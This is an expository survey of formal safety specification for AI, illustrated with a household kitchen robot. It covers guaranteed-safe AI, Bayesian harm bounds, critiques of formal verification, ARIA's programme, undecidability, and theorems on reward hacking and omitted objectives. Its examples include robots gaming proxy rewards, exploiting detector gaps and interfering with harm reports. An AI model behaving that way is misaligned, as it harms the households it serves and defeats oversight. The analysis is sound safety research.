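Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked, regardless of how hard they are to achieve. For the world model, the levels are:

- Level 0: there is no model, only assumptions hidden in the training data.
- Level 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect.
- Level 2: a learned system that generates causal models. People test it by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists already trust.
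- Level 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

A limit on the robot's own commands, such as never ordering a speed above 0.3 metres per second, can reach level 5 because it holds whatever the kitchen is like. Whether a command leads to a scald depends on the kitchen, so a rule about scalds can't reach that level. Dalrymple and colleagues expect engineers to mix levels, with stricter models for sensors than for people.

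People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable, and suggest listing what a person might do without saying how likely it is. The assumption that a person walks in any direction at up to 1.6 metres per second is one such model. It is easy to read and probably true of most adults in a kitchen, but it makes the robot very cautious.

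### How to obtain a specification of harm

The specification has eight levels. The kitchen examples here are illustrations:

| Level | Kind of specification | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The robot relies on its training |
| 1 | Human judges' intuitions | A panel watches recordings and rates them |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI nobody can inspect | "Don't let anyone get scalded" |
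| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Stay half a metre from the child |
| 4 | Formal logic with learned concepts inside it | The same rule, with a neural network deciding what is a child |
| 5 | Rules composed by AI from parts that people audit | A long rule on hot liquids, reviewed part by part |
| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | A formal definition of harm to a person |
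| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | No example exists |

For level 6, Dalrymple and colleagues simplify the definition of harm by Beckers and colleagues. A specification could then require the probability of causing harm in this sense to stay below some limit. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and say that working out the utilities and consequences in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

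A simpler option is a proxy, a quantity that usually accompanies harm and is easier to measure. Crying might be a proxy for harm to a small child, but a robot that plans to minimise crying would let her keep a knife, because she cries when someone takes it away. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and conclude that the better a robot is at planning, the more accurate its specification has to be.

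A robot could also learn the specification by observing people. Suppose a parent always puts pots at the back of the stove. She may be worried about burns, or she may like a tidy stove, and the robot cannot tell which from watching her. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that for most sources of data, even an infinite amount would not remove this ambiguity. What the robot learns also depends heavily on the learning program's assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their wishes, and people usually can't interpret what the program has learned.

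In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward but only the human knows what it is. The robot therefore has a reason to ask questions and accept correction, and a verifier could check that the robot's behaviour benefits the human within the game. Nobody has to write down the reward, but many of the problems of learning from people remain.

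Two other options avoid defining harm. A conservative specification forbids much more than harm, for example by requiring that the AI has no incentive to influence the outside world. This might suit a program that answers questions, but not a household robot, which has to move things. Alternatively, engineers can specify the behaviour of the whole machine but not its parts. For example, "the car does not hit anyone" is easy to state in terms of positions, even though nobody can write a formula for correctly recognising a pedestrian.

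Dalrymple and colleagues also sketch an application to household robots, with a specification that includes moving safely around people and "ensuring no harm comes to humans". They state this goal without formalising it, so someone would still have to supply a definition. They respond to the general difficulty of specifying safety by arguing that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification of some kind, and that better AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates differ.

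### From tests to certificates

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the verifier on eleven levels, from 0 to 10. Level 0 gives no guarantee, and levels 1 to 3 use increasingly systematic tests. At level 4, an automated tool searches from the outside for inputs that make the system fail, and at level 5 it also examines the system's internal states. Levels 6 and 7 add a guarantee that the search would eventually cover every input if it ran forever. From level 8, the verifier can also measure how much it has covered after a finite time. Level 9 gives a proven upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof that people can read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues consider only levels 8 to 10 strong guarantees.

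They think level 9 is enough for a formal proof. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one, so people need to understand only the checker. They suggest training an AI to find proofs by letting it interact only with a theorem prover. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that works for every possible program, but a developer needs one only for a particular robot, and can design the robot to make the proof easier.

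The certificate also needs support from a monitor while the robot is running. The monitor compares what happens with the world model's predictions, and a simpler backup controller takes over if they disagree, since a car in traffic can't simply switch off. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest certifying a system for a limited time, after which it has to be certified again or move to a safe state. This shortens the period the proof has to cover.

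### A bound on harm when the right model is unknown

Several world models may fit the data a robot learns from. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, calculate how likely an action is to cause harm under each plausible model, and reject the action if the highest of these probabilities exceeds a threshold. They compare the models to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority could outvote that member, so the committee acts on its most pessimistic member's estimate, which can't be lower than the true risk.

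Some members deserve little attention because their theories fit the data badly. Bengio and colleagues start with a prior probability for each theory τ and update it by Bayes' rule on the data D:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) · P(D | τ)

They then rank the theories by probability and keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let I_α be the set of theories they keep, and τ* the true theory. The bound is

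P(harm | action, τ*) ≤ max over τ in I_α of P(harm | action, τ)

If α < δ · P(τ*), this holds at all times with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The proof relies on a property of Bayes' rule, which gives a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its prior, which is greater than α. The true theory then stays in the set, because the total in the ranking rule is at most 1 and so any theory with a probability of at least α is kept.

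Suppose the kitchen robot wants to put the pot near the edge of the counter and has three theories about the child, which it considered equally likely at first:

| Theory | Probability after the data | Chance of a scald |
|---|---|---|
| She can't reach the counter | 70% | 0.1% |
| She can reach it on tiptoe | 25% | 2% |
| She will climb on a chair | 5% | 40% |

The average chance of a scald, weighted by the probabilities, is about 2.6 per cent, so a robot that rejects actions with a risk above 5 per cent would go ahead if it used the average. With α = 0.04, the third theory stays in the set, because 5 per cent is more than 4 per cent of the total. The bound is then 40 per cent, and the robot has to put the pot elsewhere. With α = 0.1, the third theory is excluded, the bound falls to 2 per cent, and the robot may go ahead. But the guarantee is weaker, because it holds with a probability of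 at least 70 per cent, compared with at least 88 per cent when α = 0.04.

A 99 per cent guarantee would require α to be below 0.0033. With a million initially equally likely theories, α would have to be below one in a hundred million. The set would then include almost every theory that the data had not practically ruled out, and one pessimistic theory is enough to block an action. The designer also has to assume that the true theory is on the list and guess a lower limit for its prior.

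Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The average payout of each arm depended on ten hidden binary numbers, which gave 1,024 possible theories. The machine exploded if a payout exceeded a certain level, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. Over 10,000 runs, explosions were frequent with α close to 1, because the method rejected few actions. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. A small α prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems.

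This method doesn't require a written definition of harm, but it needs a source of data about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. They point out that such data can fit more than one theory of harm. If the robot learns from reports of scalds and every scald is reported, the data fit equally well with the theory that harm means a scald and the theory that harm means a reported scald. More data of the same kind won't show which is correct. A small α very probably keeps both theories in the set, so the robot can refuse to interfere with the reports, provided such interference is harm under the correct theory.

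### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Dickson (2024) argues that none of this will produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. He accepts that engineers use models to estimate how often a bridge or a drone will fail. But he objects to calling such an estimate a guarantee, because a proof is about symbols, which only approximate the physical world.

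Dickson's main example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the design of its onboard computer system was free of certain errors. The proof did not cover the descent, the weather or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 per cent to about 40.

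Dickson then asks what a proof about harm to people would require. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, among other applications, a machine that makes DNA but refuses any sequence that could be used to harm human health. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers could simulate one very simple cell for about 20 minutes at most, and a body has some 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by another critic, compares the biology needed for such a proof to a thousand years of progress.

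Even a perfect model needs data about the initial conditions. Dickson notes that researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the kitchen robot. Its equations may describe a falling pot perfectly, but it also needs data showing that the handle is loose and that a child is sitting behind the door.

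Dickson does not expect AI to close these gaps soon either. He agrees that AI is getting better at finding proofs, but sees little evidence that it can supply the missing models and measurements. Even with a proof about a machine, a buyer would still have to know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with the same wiring and no hidden defects, and that would take continuous physical inspection.

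### How far the replies go

Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the objection that the world is too complex to model. One answer is to include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a policy that is proven safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

This expresses the gap between model and world as a number, but the guarantee can weaken quickly. Suppose ε is one in a million and the robot takes ten steps a second. After an hour, or 36,000 steps, the guarantee is 96 per cent. After eight hours it is 75 per cent. Certifying the robot for short periods helps only if a check at the end of each period shows that the model is still right. Justifying the value of ε also requires the kind of evidence from experience that the proof was supposed to improve on.

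They also argue that an AI capable of carrying out complicated, dangerous plans must have an accurate picture of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't help much in a kitchen, where a robot with a poor model can scald someone by accident. It also doesn't follow that people could read or audit an accurate model. Their third answer, which is stronger, is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Dickson is right that a proof covers only the model, but an engineer's confidence in a test is equally limited by assumptions about the world.

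A commenter on Dickson's essay says that he attacks a more ambitious claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. One of their examples, a DNA machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, doesn't require simulating a body, because the machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences. But they also propose a broader version that rejects anything that could be used to make substances harmful to health, and Dickson's objection holds for that version. Safety rules for the kitchen can also be narrow or broad. Checking "never put the pot within 20 centimetres of the edge" takes only a ruler, but checking "never put the pot where someone will get hurt" requires predicting what the household will do.

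A proof can also use limits instead of a detailed simulation. The braking calculation required only a minimum deceleration from the brakes, not a model of the brake pads' chemistry. This meets Dickson's demand for complete models wherever a few measurable limits determine whether harm occurs, which is often true of collisions but rarely of allergies or infections.

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an essay written in reply to this kind of scepticism, tries to show that a partial guarantee is feasible for a machine in the physical world. It builds the guarantee in layers:

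1. The car's software runs on a microkernel, a small operating-system core, with a proof that errors such as buffer overflows cannot occur.
2. Engineers measure how often the sensors fail and combine the rates, as they do for other hardware.
3. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety supplies the definition of safe driving.
4. A neural network drives, and simpler, verified code blocks any command that breaks the rules.

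If every layer works, the car causes a crash only when its sensors are wrong, and the essay treats the probability of that as known and low. The essay acknowledges that such a proof has the form "if Newtonian physics is correct, the car will not crash in this situation". It also acknowledges that it is adding proofs to a largely solved problem, and that the method would not solve AI safety in general.

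This is a good answer to the claim that formal methods are no use for physical machines. It also avoids most of the problem of modelling people, because it assumes that others obey the traffic rules. If another driver or a pedestrian breaks them, the guarantee no longer holds. The essay treats a person who hides a stop sign to cause a crash as a matter for criminal law. A kitchen has no equivalent of the traffic rules. A two-year-old has no duties that a robot could rely on, and a parent would hardly accept that the robot was blameless because the child moved unexpectedly.

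The second layer is also less settled than the essay suggests. Engineers can measure how often a camera breaks, but it is harder to measure how often a neural network fails to recognise a person in an unusual position, since nobody knows how often unusual positions occur. Dickson's objection about incomplete data therefore partly remains. He expects formal methods to help make cars and drones safer, and mainly denies that these vehicles will come with proofs that they never crash, a claim the essay does not make.

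Another way to deal with a neural network is to replace it with ordinary code. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk in favour of the approach, describes a tool that analysed a network trained to add numbers and wrote out its method as a program. A formal proof then showed that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example, and argues that AI with human-level abilities should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, as untested drugs are. However, addition has an exact definition, so the example does not show how to define harm exactly.

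### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple later led an attempt to build these parts at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a budget of £59m. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks its outputs against a specification.

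Both parts of the plan have changed. The programme's leadership said in a November 2025 interview that it had cancelled a planned team for machine-learning research because AI companies were improving so fast that the abilities the team was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway (ARIA, 2025). Ammann, who has taken over from Dalrymple, writes in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18m for this work went to software tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

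Its output so far is mainly research and tools in development. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work at the universities of Manchester and Kent on the mathematics of modelling languages and probabilistic programs. ARIA also funded six teams to study how specifications can reflect society's values. More recently, it committed £22m to eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware, including code that runs on millions of Android devices. Ammann cites an earlier American programme as evidence that verified software can withstand attack on a real machine. In that programme, verified components held up when testers tried to break into systems that included a manned helicopter.

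The move to cybersecurity fits Dickson's expectation that formal methods would do best on software, though ARIA gives other reasons for it. Software is the easiest case for a world model because a program is already a formal object. Ammann also treats some of Dickson's objections as open problems. One is how a regulator can know that a proof applies to the system it is inspecting. Another is that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully.

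The programme is due to end in late 2027. As of May 2026, its tools were fully funded, but some of the money for applications had not yet been allocated. Ammann's list of possible applications includes "robotics in human environments", medical devices and water treatment.

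## Theorems on the limits of written specifications

Critics often group together theorems that describe three different limits. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that, even for software, a rule can be exact and yet no single procedure can check it for every program. This limit is called undecidability. Later theorems concern the specification itself. They describe omission, in which a rule leaves out something people value, and over-optimisation, in which a robot pursues a written score so far that it does worse by the standard the score was meant to represent.

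### Rice's theorem

Suppose a program V could read any robot's code and always determine correctly whether that robot will ever tip over its pot. An engineer could then write a robot program that runs V on its own code, tips over the pot if V returns "no", and stands still forever if V returns "yes". V is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any such property that some programs have and others lack. Properties of the code itself, such as its length, are still easy to check.

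The difficulty also arises for programs that don't refer to themselves. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. If the forbidden action is tipping the pot, the robot is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. No counterexample is known below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the robot would pass any practical test.

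The rule in this example, "The robot tips the pot at no step t", is short, exact and complete, but there is no general way to check it. Pérez-Acle also proves that, for prohibitions, anyone who watches the robot for long enough will see a violation if there is one, but no kind of checkable evidence can confirm all the safe programs. For a rule such as "every request eventually gets an answer", no procedure can confirm all the compliant programs or all the violating ones.

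A real robot has finite memory and runs for a finite time, so whether its program performs a forbidden action is decidable in principle. One can check the first T steps by running the program for T steps, but a checker that is right about every program needs essentially that long on some of them. A program with m bits of memory can be in 2^m states, or about 10³⁰ states for 100 bits. These are worst cases, and in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty comes from programs built to defeat the checker and is not typical.

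### Building only programs that can be checked

Engineers can reply, as Dalrymple and colleagues did, that they need to check only the programs they choose to build. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system does what its designers intend. They propose building systems from a finite set of parts that provably have the desired property, combined only in ways that preserve it. This method can produce infinitely many systems, all of which have the property.

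Their main requirement is that the program always halts, meaning that it finishes after a finite number of steps. An ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of simple operations on each input. An input of L bits has 2^L possible values, so an engineer could in principle run the network on all of them and check each output. This is impossible in practice even for a picture of 100 black-and-white pixels, because a computer that checked a billion pictures a second would need about 40 trillion years.

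Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as it is produced. A judge function J(i, o) returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. Otherwise, the system replaces o with an acceptable output. Like a safety filter, this works whatever the network has learned, but it requires at least one acceptable output for every input. A robot that is already too close to a child to stop may not have one.

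Loops can break the guarantee. A robot senses and acts over and over, so a program that halts in every cycle may still run forever as a whole. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. Another option is an objective of the form

U = R − C(t)

where R is the reward and C(t) is a cost of time that eventually exceeds any reward. For a household robot, the final state would also have to be safe.

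Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a machine that halts is not necessarily aligned with what people want. Halting only makes it decidable whether the machine is aligned. They also assume that somebody has already written the judge function, which is the specification. Their reply to Rice's theorem is good, but it doesn't help decide which outputs the judge function should accept.

Pérez-Acle proposes a similar solution. To approve programs without classifying all of them, a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. A household needs only one good robot program, so it loses little if the gatekeeper rejects many other safe ones.

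Some critics draw broader conclusions than undecidability theorems support. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that every non-trivial alignment property of an AGI is undecidable if the AGI can carry out any computation. But Rice's theorem does not show that any particular program is impossible to verify. The paper also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a safe AI might have no proof of its safety within a given formal framework. However, a developer who can't find a proof for one design can try another. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) infers from the undecidability of halting that artificial agents cannot predict the outcome of their algorithms before running them. This is false for many programs, such as a loop that counts to ten, which anyone can tell in advance will stop.

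### Objectives that omit something people value

Even if every program were easy to check, the specification could leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose objective mentions only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another.

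For example, suppose a household robot has 12 units of effort to share among speed, distance from people and quiet. The household values each at the square root of the effort spent on it:

true value = √speed + √distance + √quiet

The designer forgets about quiet, so the written score is only √speed + √distance.

| Speed, distance, quiet | Written score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
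| 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

When a robot starts in the first row and raises its written score, the household is better off at first. After the equal split, the written score keeps rising, from 4 to 4.9, while the true value falls from 6 to 4.9. A designer who saw only the early improvement would have good reason to trust the score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the specification is at its lowest possible value in that state. If a robot scored on speed but not on quietness were still putting any effort into being quiet, it could shift a little of that effort to speed and raise its score, so the optimisation would not have finished.

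The loss in this example is limited because the effort spent on quiet can't fall below zero. A second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large, whichever attributes the objective mentions. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This can happen when each attribute adds less and less value as it grows. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough to cause such a loss.

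These results assume that all the attributes compete for the same resources. If a robot that keeps its distance also moves slowly and makes less noise, the household may get quiet without using extra resources. The results also assume that the robot maximizes its score. A robot that stopped at the equal split would give the household the best possible result.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study remedies, one of which is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant. If quiet stays at 4, any gain in the written score is an equal gain in true value. However, the robot would have to preserve things that nobody listed, which is the aim of side-effect penalties.

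Another remedy is to keep revising the objective. In one version, the person names two attributes at each step: the one where extra effort would add the most value and the one where it would add the least. The robot adjusts those two and holds everything else constant. Starting from 2, 2, 8, if the person names speed and quiet, the robot moves to 5, 2, 5. If the person then names distance and speed, it moves to 3.5, 3.5, 5. The true value rises from 5.66 to 5.89 and then to 5.98, and further steps bring it towards 6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under some conditions on the shape of the value and resource functions, this procedure converges on the best outcome. But the person has to know what is most lacking at each step and correct the objective in time. A household can do this for noise, but with scalds the correction would come after the injury.

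An objective can also go wrong by including too much. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the written reward gives a small reward for an intermediate step and a large one for the goal. Reaching the goal forces the agent to spend a long time in another state, so it earns more on average by staying at the intermediate step. Similarly, a kitchen robot that earned a small reward for holding a pot, a necessary step in delivering it, might never put the pot down.

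### Proxy rewards that cannot be gamed

The written score in these examples is a proxy for what the household really wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a robot can safely improve its proxy reward without any risk of lowering the true one. Let J(π) be the average total reward of a policy π. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

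J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A robot that switches from π to π′ raises its written score and makes things worse.

Leaving something the owner values out of a proxy reward is sometimes harmless. One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. If the proxy omits only the kitchen, it is unhackable as long as the robot never leaves to chance whether it cleans a room, because a dirty kitchen can then cancel out the gain from an extra clean room but never outweigh it.

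The result changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic nine days out of ten and never cleans the kitchen, while another cleans the attic eight days out of ten and the kitchen every day. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, 0.9 to 0.8, but the second is worth more to the owner, 1.8 to 0.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the robot may use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The proof is simplest for a robot that can toss a weighted coin at the start and stick to the result:

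1. Take a policy that is best by both measures and one that is worst by both. These exist if the proxy is unhackable and neither measure is constant.
2. Let the robot follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, this mixture takes every value in between.
3. Any other policy then equals some mixture in true value, with λ = a, and some mixture in proxy value, with λ = b.
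4. If a and b differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than the policy by one measure and worse by the other, so the proxy is hackable.
5. For an unhackable proxy, a = b for every policy, so both measures rank all policies in the same order.

A harder proof covers robots that make a new random choice at each step. The result also holds if the robot considers only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

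If the robot chooses from only a finite set of policies, and they don't all behave the same way, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. However, the proof constructs this proxy by gradually changing the true reward until two policies tie, so it doesn't help a designer who can't write down the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues say their own definition of hackability is arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if no learning program would ever find them. For example, a dishwashing reward would give a robot no credit for solving climate change, but a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do that. They say a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), researchers trained agents on nine flawed proxies.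 Some gave goals the wrong weights, others measured the wrong thing, and others covered too small an area. According to Skalse and colleagues, five of the nine led to hacking.

A more lenient definition compares the optimised robot with an existing one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and counts a result as hacking only if the true reward falls below that of the base policy. In the 12-unit example, the optimised robot has a true value of 4.9, which is worse than an equal split but better than the 3.5 of a robot that spends all its effort on quiet. Whether the behaviour meets this part of the definition therefore depends on which robot the household had before. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy and proves that,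 under its assumptions, the corrected proxy is not hackable in this weaker sense.

### Incomplete contracts

None of these theorems shows that designers will in fact leave things out. Economists and legal scholars have studied why people do so when they write contracts, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply their explanations to robots. A complete contract would state what a worker earns for every action in every circumstance, and so align the worker's interests perfectly with the employer's. Such contracts are routinely impossible to write, for reasons that have parallels in the design of rewards:

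- People can't think of every circumstance.
- Working out and drafting further terms can cost more than it is worth.
- Some things are impossible to describe clearly or to prove to a court, just as some rewards are impossible to implement with known learning methods.
- The parties may prefer to leave a gap and fill it when they know more, just as a designer may plan to revise a reward.

Even a simple contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not mention what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in written rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

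They also draw on economic research about jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend too much time on test practice and too little on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, a self-driving car might need a weaker reward for speed so that a less reliable reward for cooperating with other drivers has more effect. But a teacher on a fixed salary may still care about creativity for its own sake, whereas a robot with a weaker reward for speed has no reason to be quiet unless something in its objective favours quiet.

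Contracts work despite their gaps because courts and customs supply the missing terms. If someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room and a vase later appears in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes ignores the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to this problem will let robots consult such outside norms.

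"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" argues that writing all the relevant norms into a robot is as impossible as writing a complete contract, and that a general rule to change as little as possible would not work either. Suppose a robot is carrying boxes and a vase stands in its path. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody may care whether the vase breaks, unless it is sacred to the patients.

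This is an argument by analogy, not a theorem, and it does not support giving up on written rules, because incomplete contracts are still useful and people still write down the terms that matter most to them. The gaps are tolerable partly because a court can order compensation afterwards, though money makes up for a broken vase much better than for a scalded child. Philosophers have made the stronger claim that some concepts are too open-ended for any list of terms to define fully.

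### Which limits affect constraints

Designers can respond to the problems of objectives by writing safety as a constraint. The three limits affect the two forms differently:

| Limit | Constraint | Objective | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | Yes | Yes | Build only programs that someone can check |
| Omission | Yes | Yes | Revise the specification, or limit other changes |
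| Over-optimisation | Only through an objective pursued alongside it | Yes | Limit the policies available or how far the robot optimises |

"Never tip the pot" is a constraint, and Rice's theorem applies to it directly. Designers can also leave things out of constraints. In the 12-unit example, suppose the designer requires at least 4 units for distance and lets the robot maximise speed. The robot allocates 8 units to speed, 4 to distance and 0 to quiet, for a true value of 4.8, because neither the constraint nor the objective includes quiet. If the designer also requires at least 4 units for quiet, the robot allocates 4 units to each, and the true value rises to 6.

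A constraint on its own is not subject to over-optimisation, because a robot gains nothing from exceeding the requirement. Skalse and colleagues therefore list learning under constraints among the possible alternatives to maximising a reward. But if the robot's objective favours doing less, it will do only what the constraint requires. If the designer requires only 1 unit for quiet, the robot chooses 7, 4, 1, and the true value falls to 5.6.

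A strong optimiser can also find gaps in a constraint. Suppose a neural network detects whether a child is within half a metre, but misses children under blankets. A robot that tries many routes to find the fastest may learn to drive past the blanket, so optimising for speed makes it more likely to exploit the gap.

A conservative constraint, which forbids more than the harm itself, can still make up for some omissions. For example, a rule that no robot may carry boiling water while a child is in the kitchen covers splashes, loose handles, running children and accidents that nobody has thought of. The rule also makes the robot less useful, because on most evenings a person has to carry the pot instead.

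## Philosophical arguments that rules cannot anticipate every case

The theorems show what happens when a specification leaves something out. Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that, in a place as varied as a kitchen, every specification will leave out something important. Their arguments concern how words work, what anyone can know in advance and who should bear a risk. These overlap with the reasons why contracts are incomplete, but go further.

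### Open texture

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that ordinary concepts have an "open texture". In one of his examples, a creature that seems to be a cat later grows to a gigantic size, or revives after dying. Nobody has settled whether such a creature is a cat, because nobody has needed to. Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness because a word like "cat" has hardly any unclear cases until an unforeseen one turns up, whereas a vague word like "near" already has many. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* quotes Waismann's explanation that we cannot foresee every circumstance in which a statement would be true or false.

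Applied to a robot, the argument is:

1. Safety rules use ordinary concepts such as "child", "hot" and "unattended".
2. People have settled how to apply these concepts only to cases they have met or imagined.
3. A robot in a home will meet cases that nobody imagined.
4. So a safety rule will sometimes have no settled application.

The first premise is false for some rules. "Never move faster than 0.3 metres per second" uses only measured quantities, so no strange creature could make it unclear. But a designer who replaces every ordinary concept with a measured one usually ends up with a different rule. For example, the rescue robot that supposedly obeyed Asimov's First Law only avoided heat.

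The third premise also needs care. A household robot might mistake a life-size doll for a child, or miss a child under a blanket. In both cases people know the right answer, so better sensors would help the robot. Open texture might arise instead when a rule forbids leaving a child unattended near a hot stove and her grandmother is watching her by video call. Even when every fact is known, it is unclear whether the child is unattended. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not satisfactorily separating points about meaning from points about knowledge. Engineers need this distinction to decide whether to improve a robot's sensors or its rules.

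Even if the conclusion is true, the robot may still be safe, because a rule can forbid more than necessary. The designer can program the robot to treat anything that might be a child as a child. Suppose the robot makes 100 trips a day, a child is near on 10 of them, and something doubtful is near on another 30. If the robot only has to take a detour that adds six seconds, the doubtful cases add three minutes a day. If it has to abandon the trip, it loses 30 of the 90 trips it could have made.

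This reply works only when one reading of the rule is clearly more cautious. Suppose the robot must also pull children away from the stove. If it assumes that anyone who might be a child is one, it will sometimes grab a short adult holding a hot pan. If it assumes they are adults, it may let a child burn herself.

### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers have dealt with unforeseen cases for much longer than engineers. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) discusses a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but people could dispute whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concludes that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases.

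Another legal philosopher, Fuller (1958), replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* that even the core depends on what the rule is for. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. It is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller largely accepted the idea of a penumbra but objected to the idea that language alone fixes the core.

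Fuller's other example is a law that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who fell asleep sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a late train. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but had not yet fallen asleep. Under a literal reading, the passenger is guilty and the man with the pillow is not. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined only the man with the pillow would be unfaithful to the law. He thinks a rule seems easy to apply when its purpose is so clear that we rely on that purpose without noticing.

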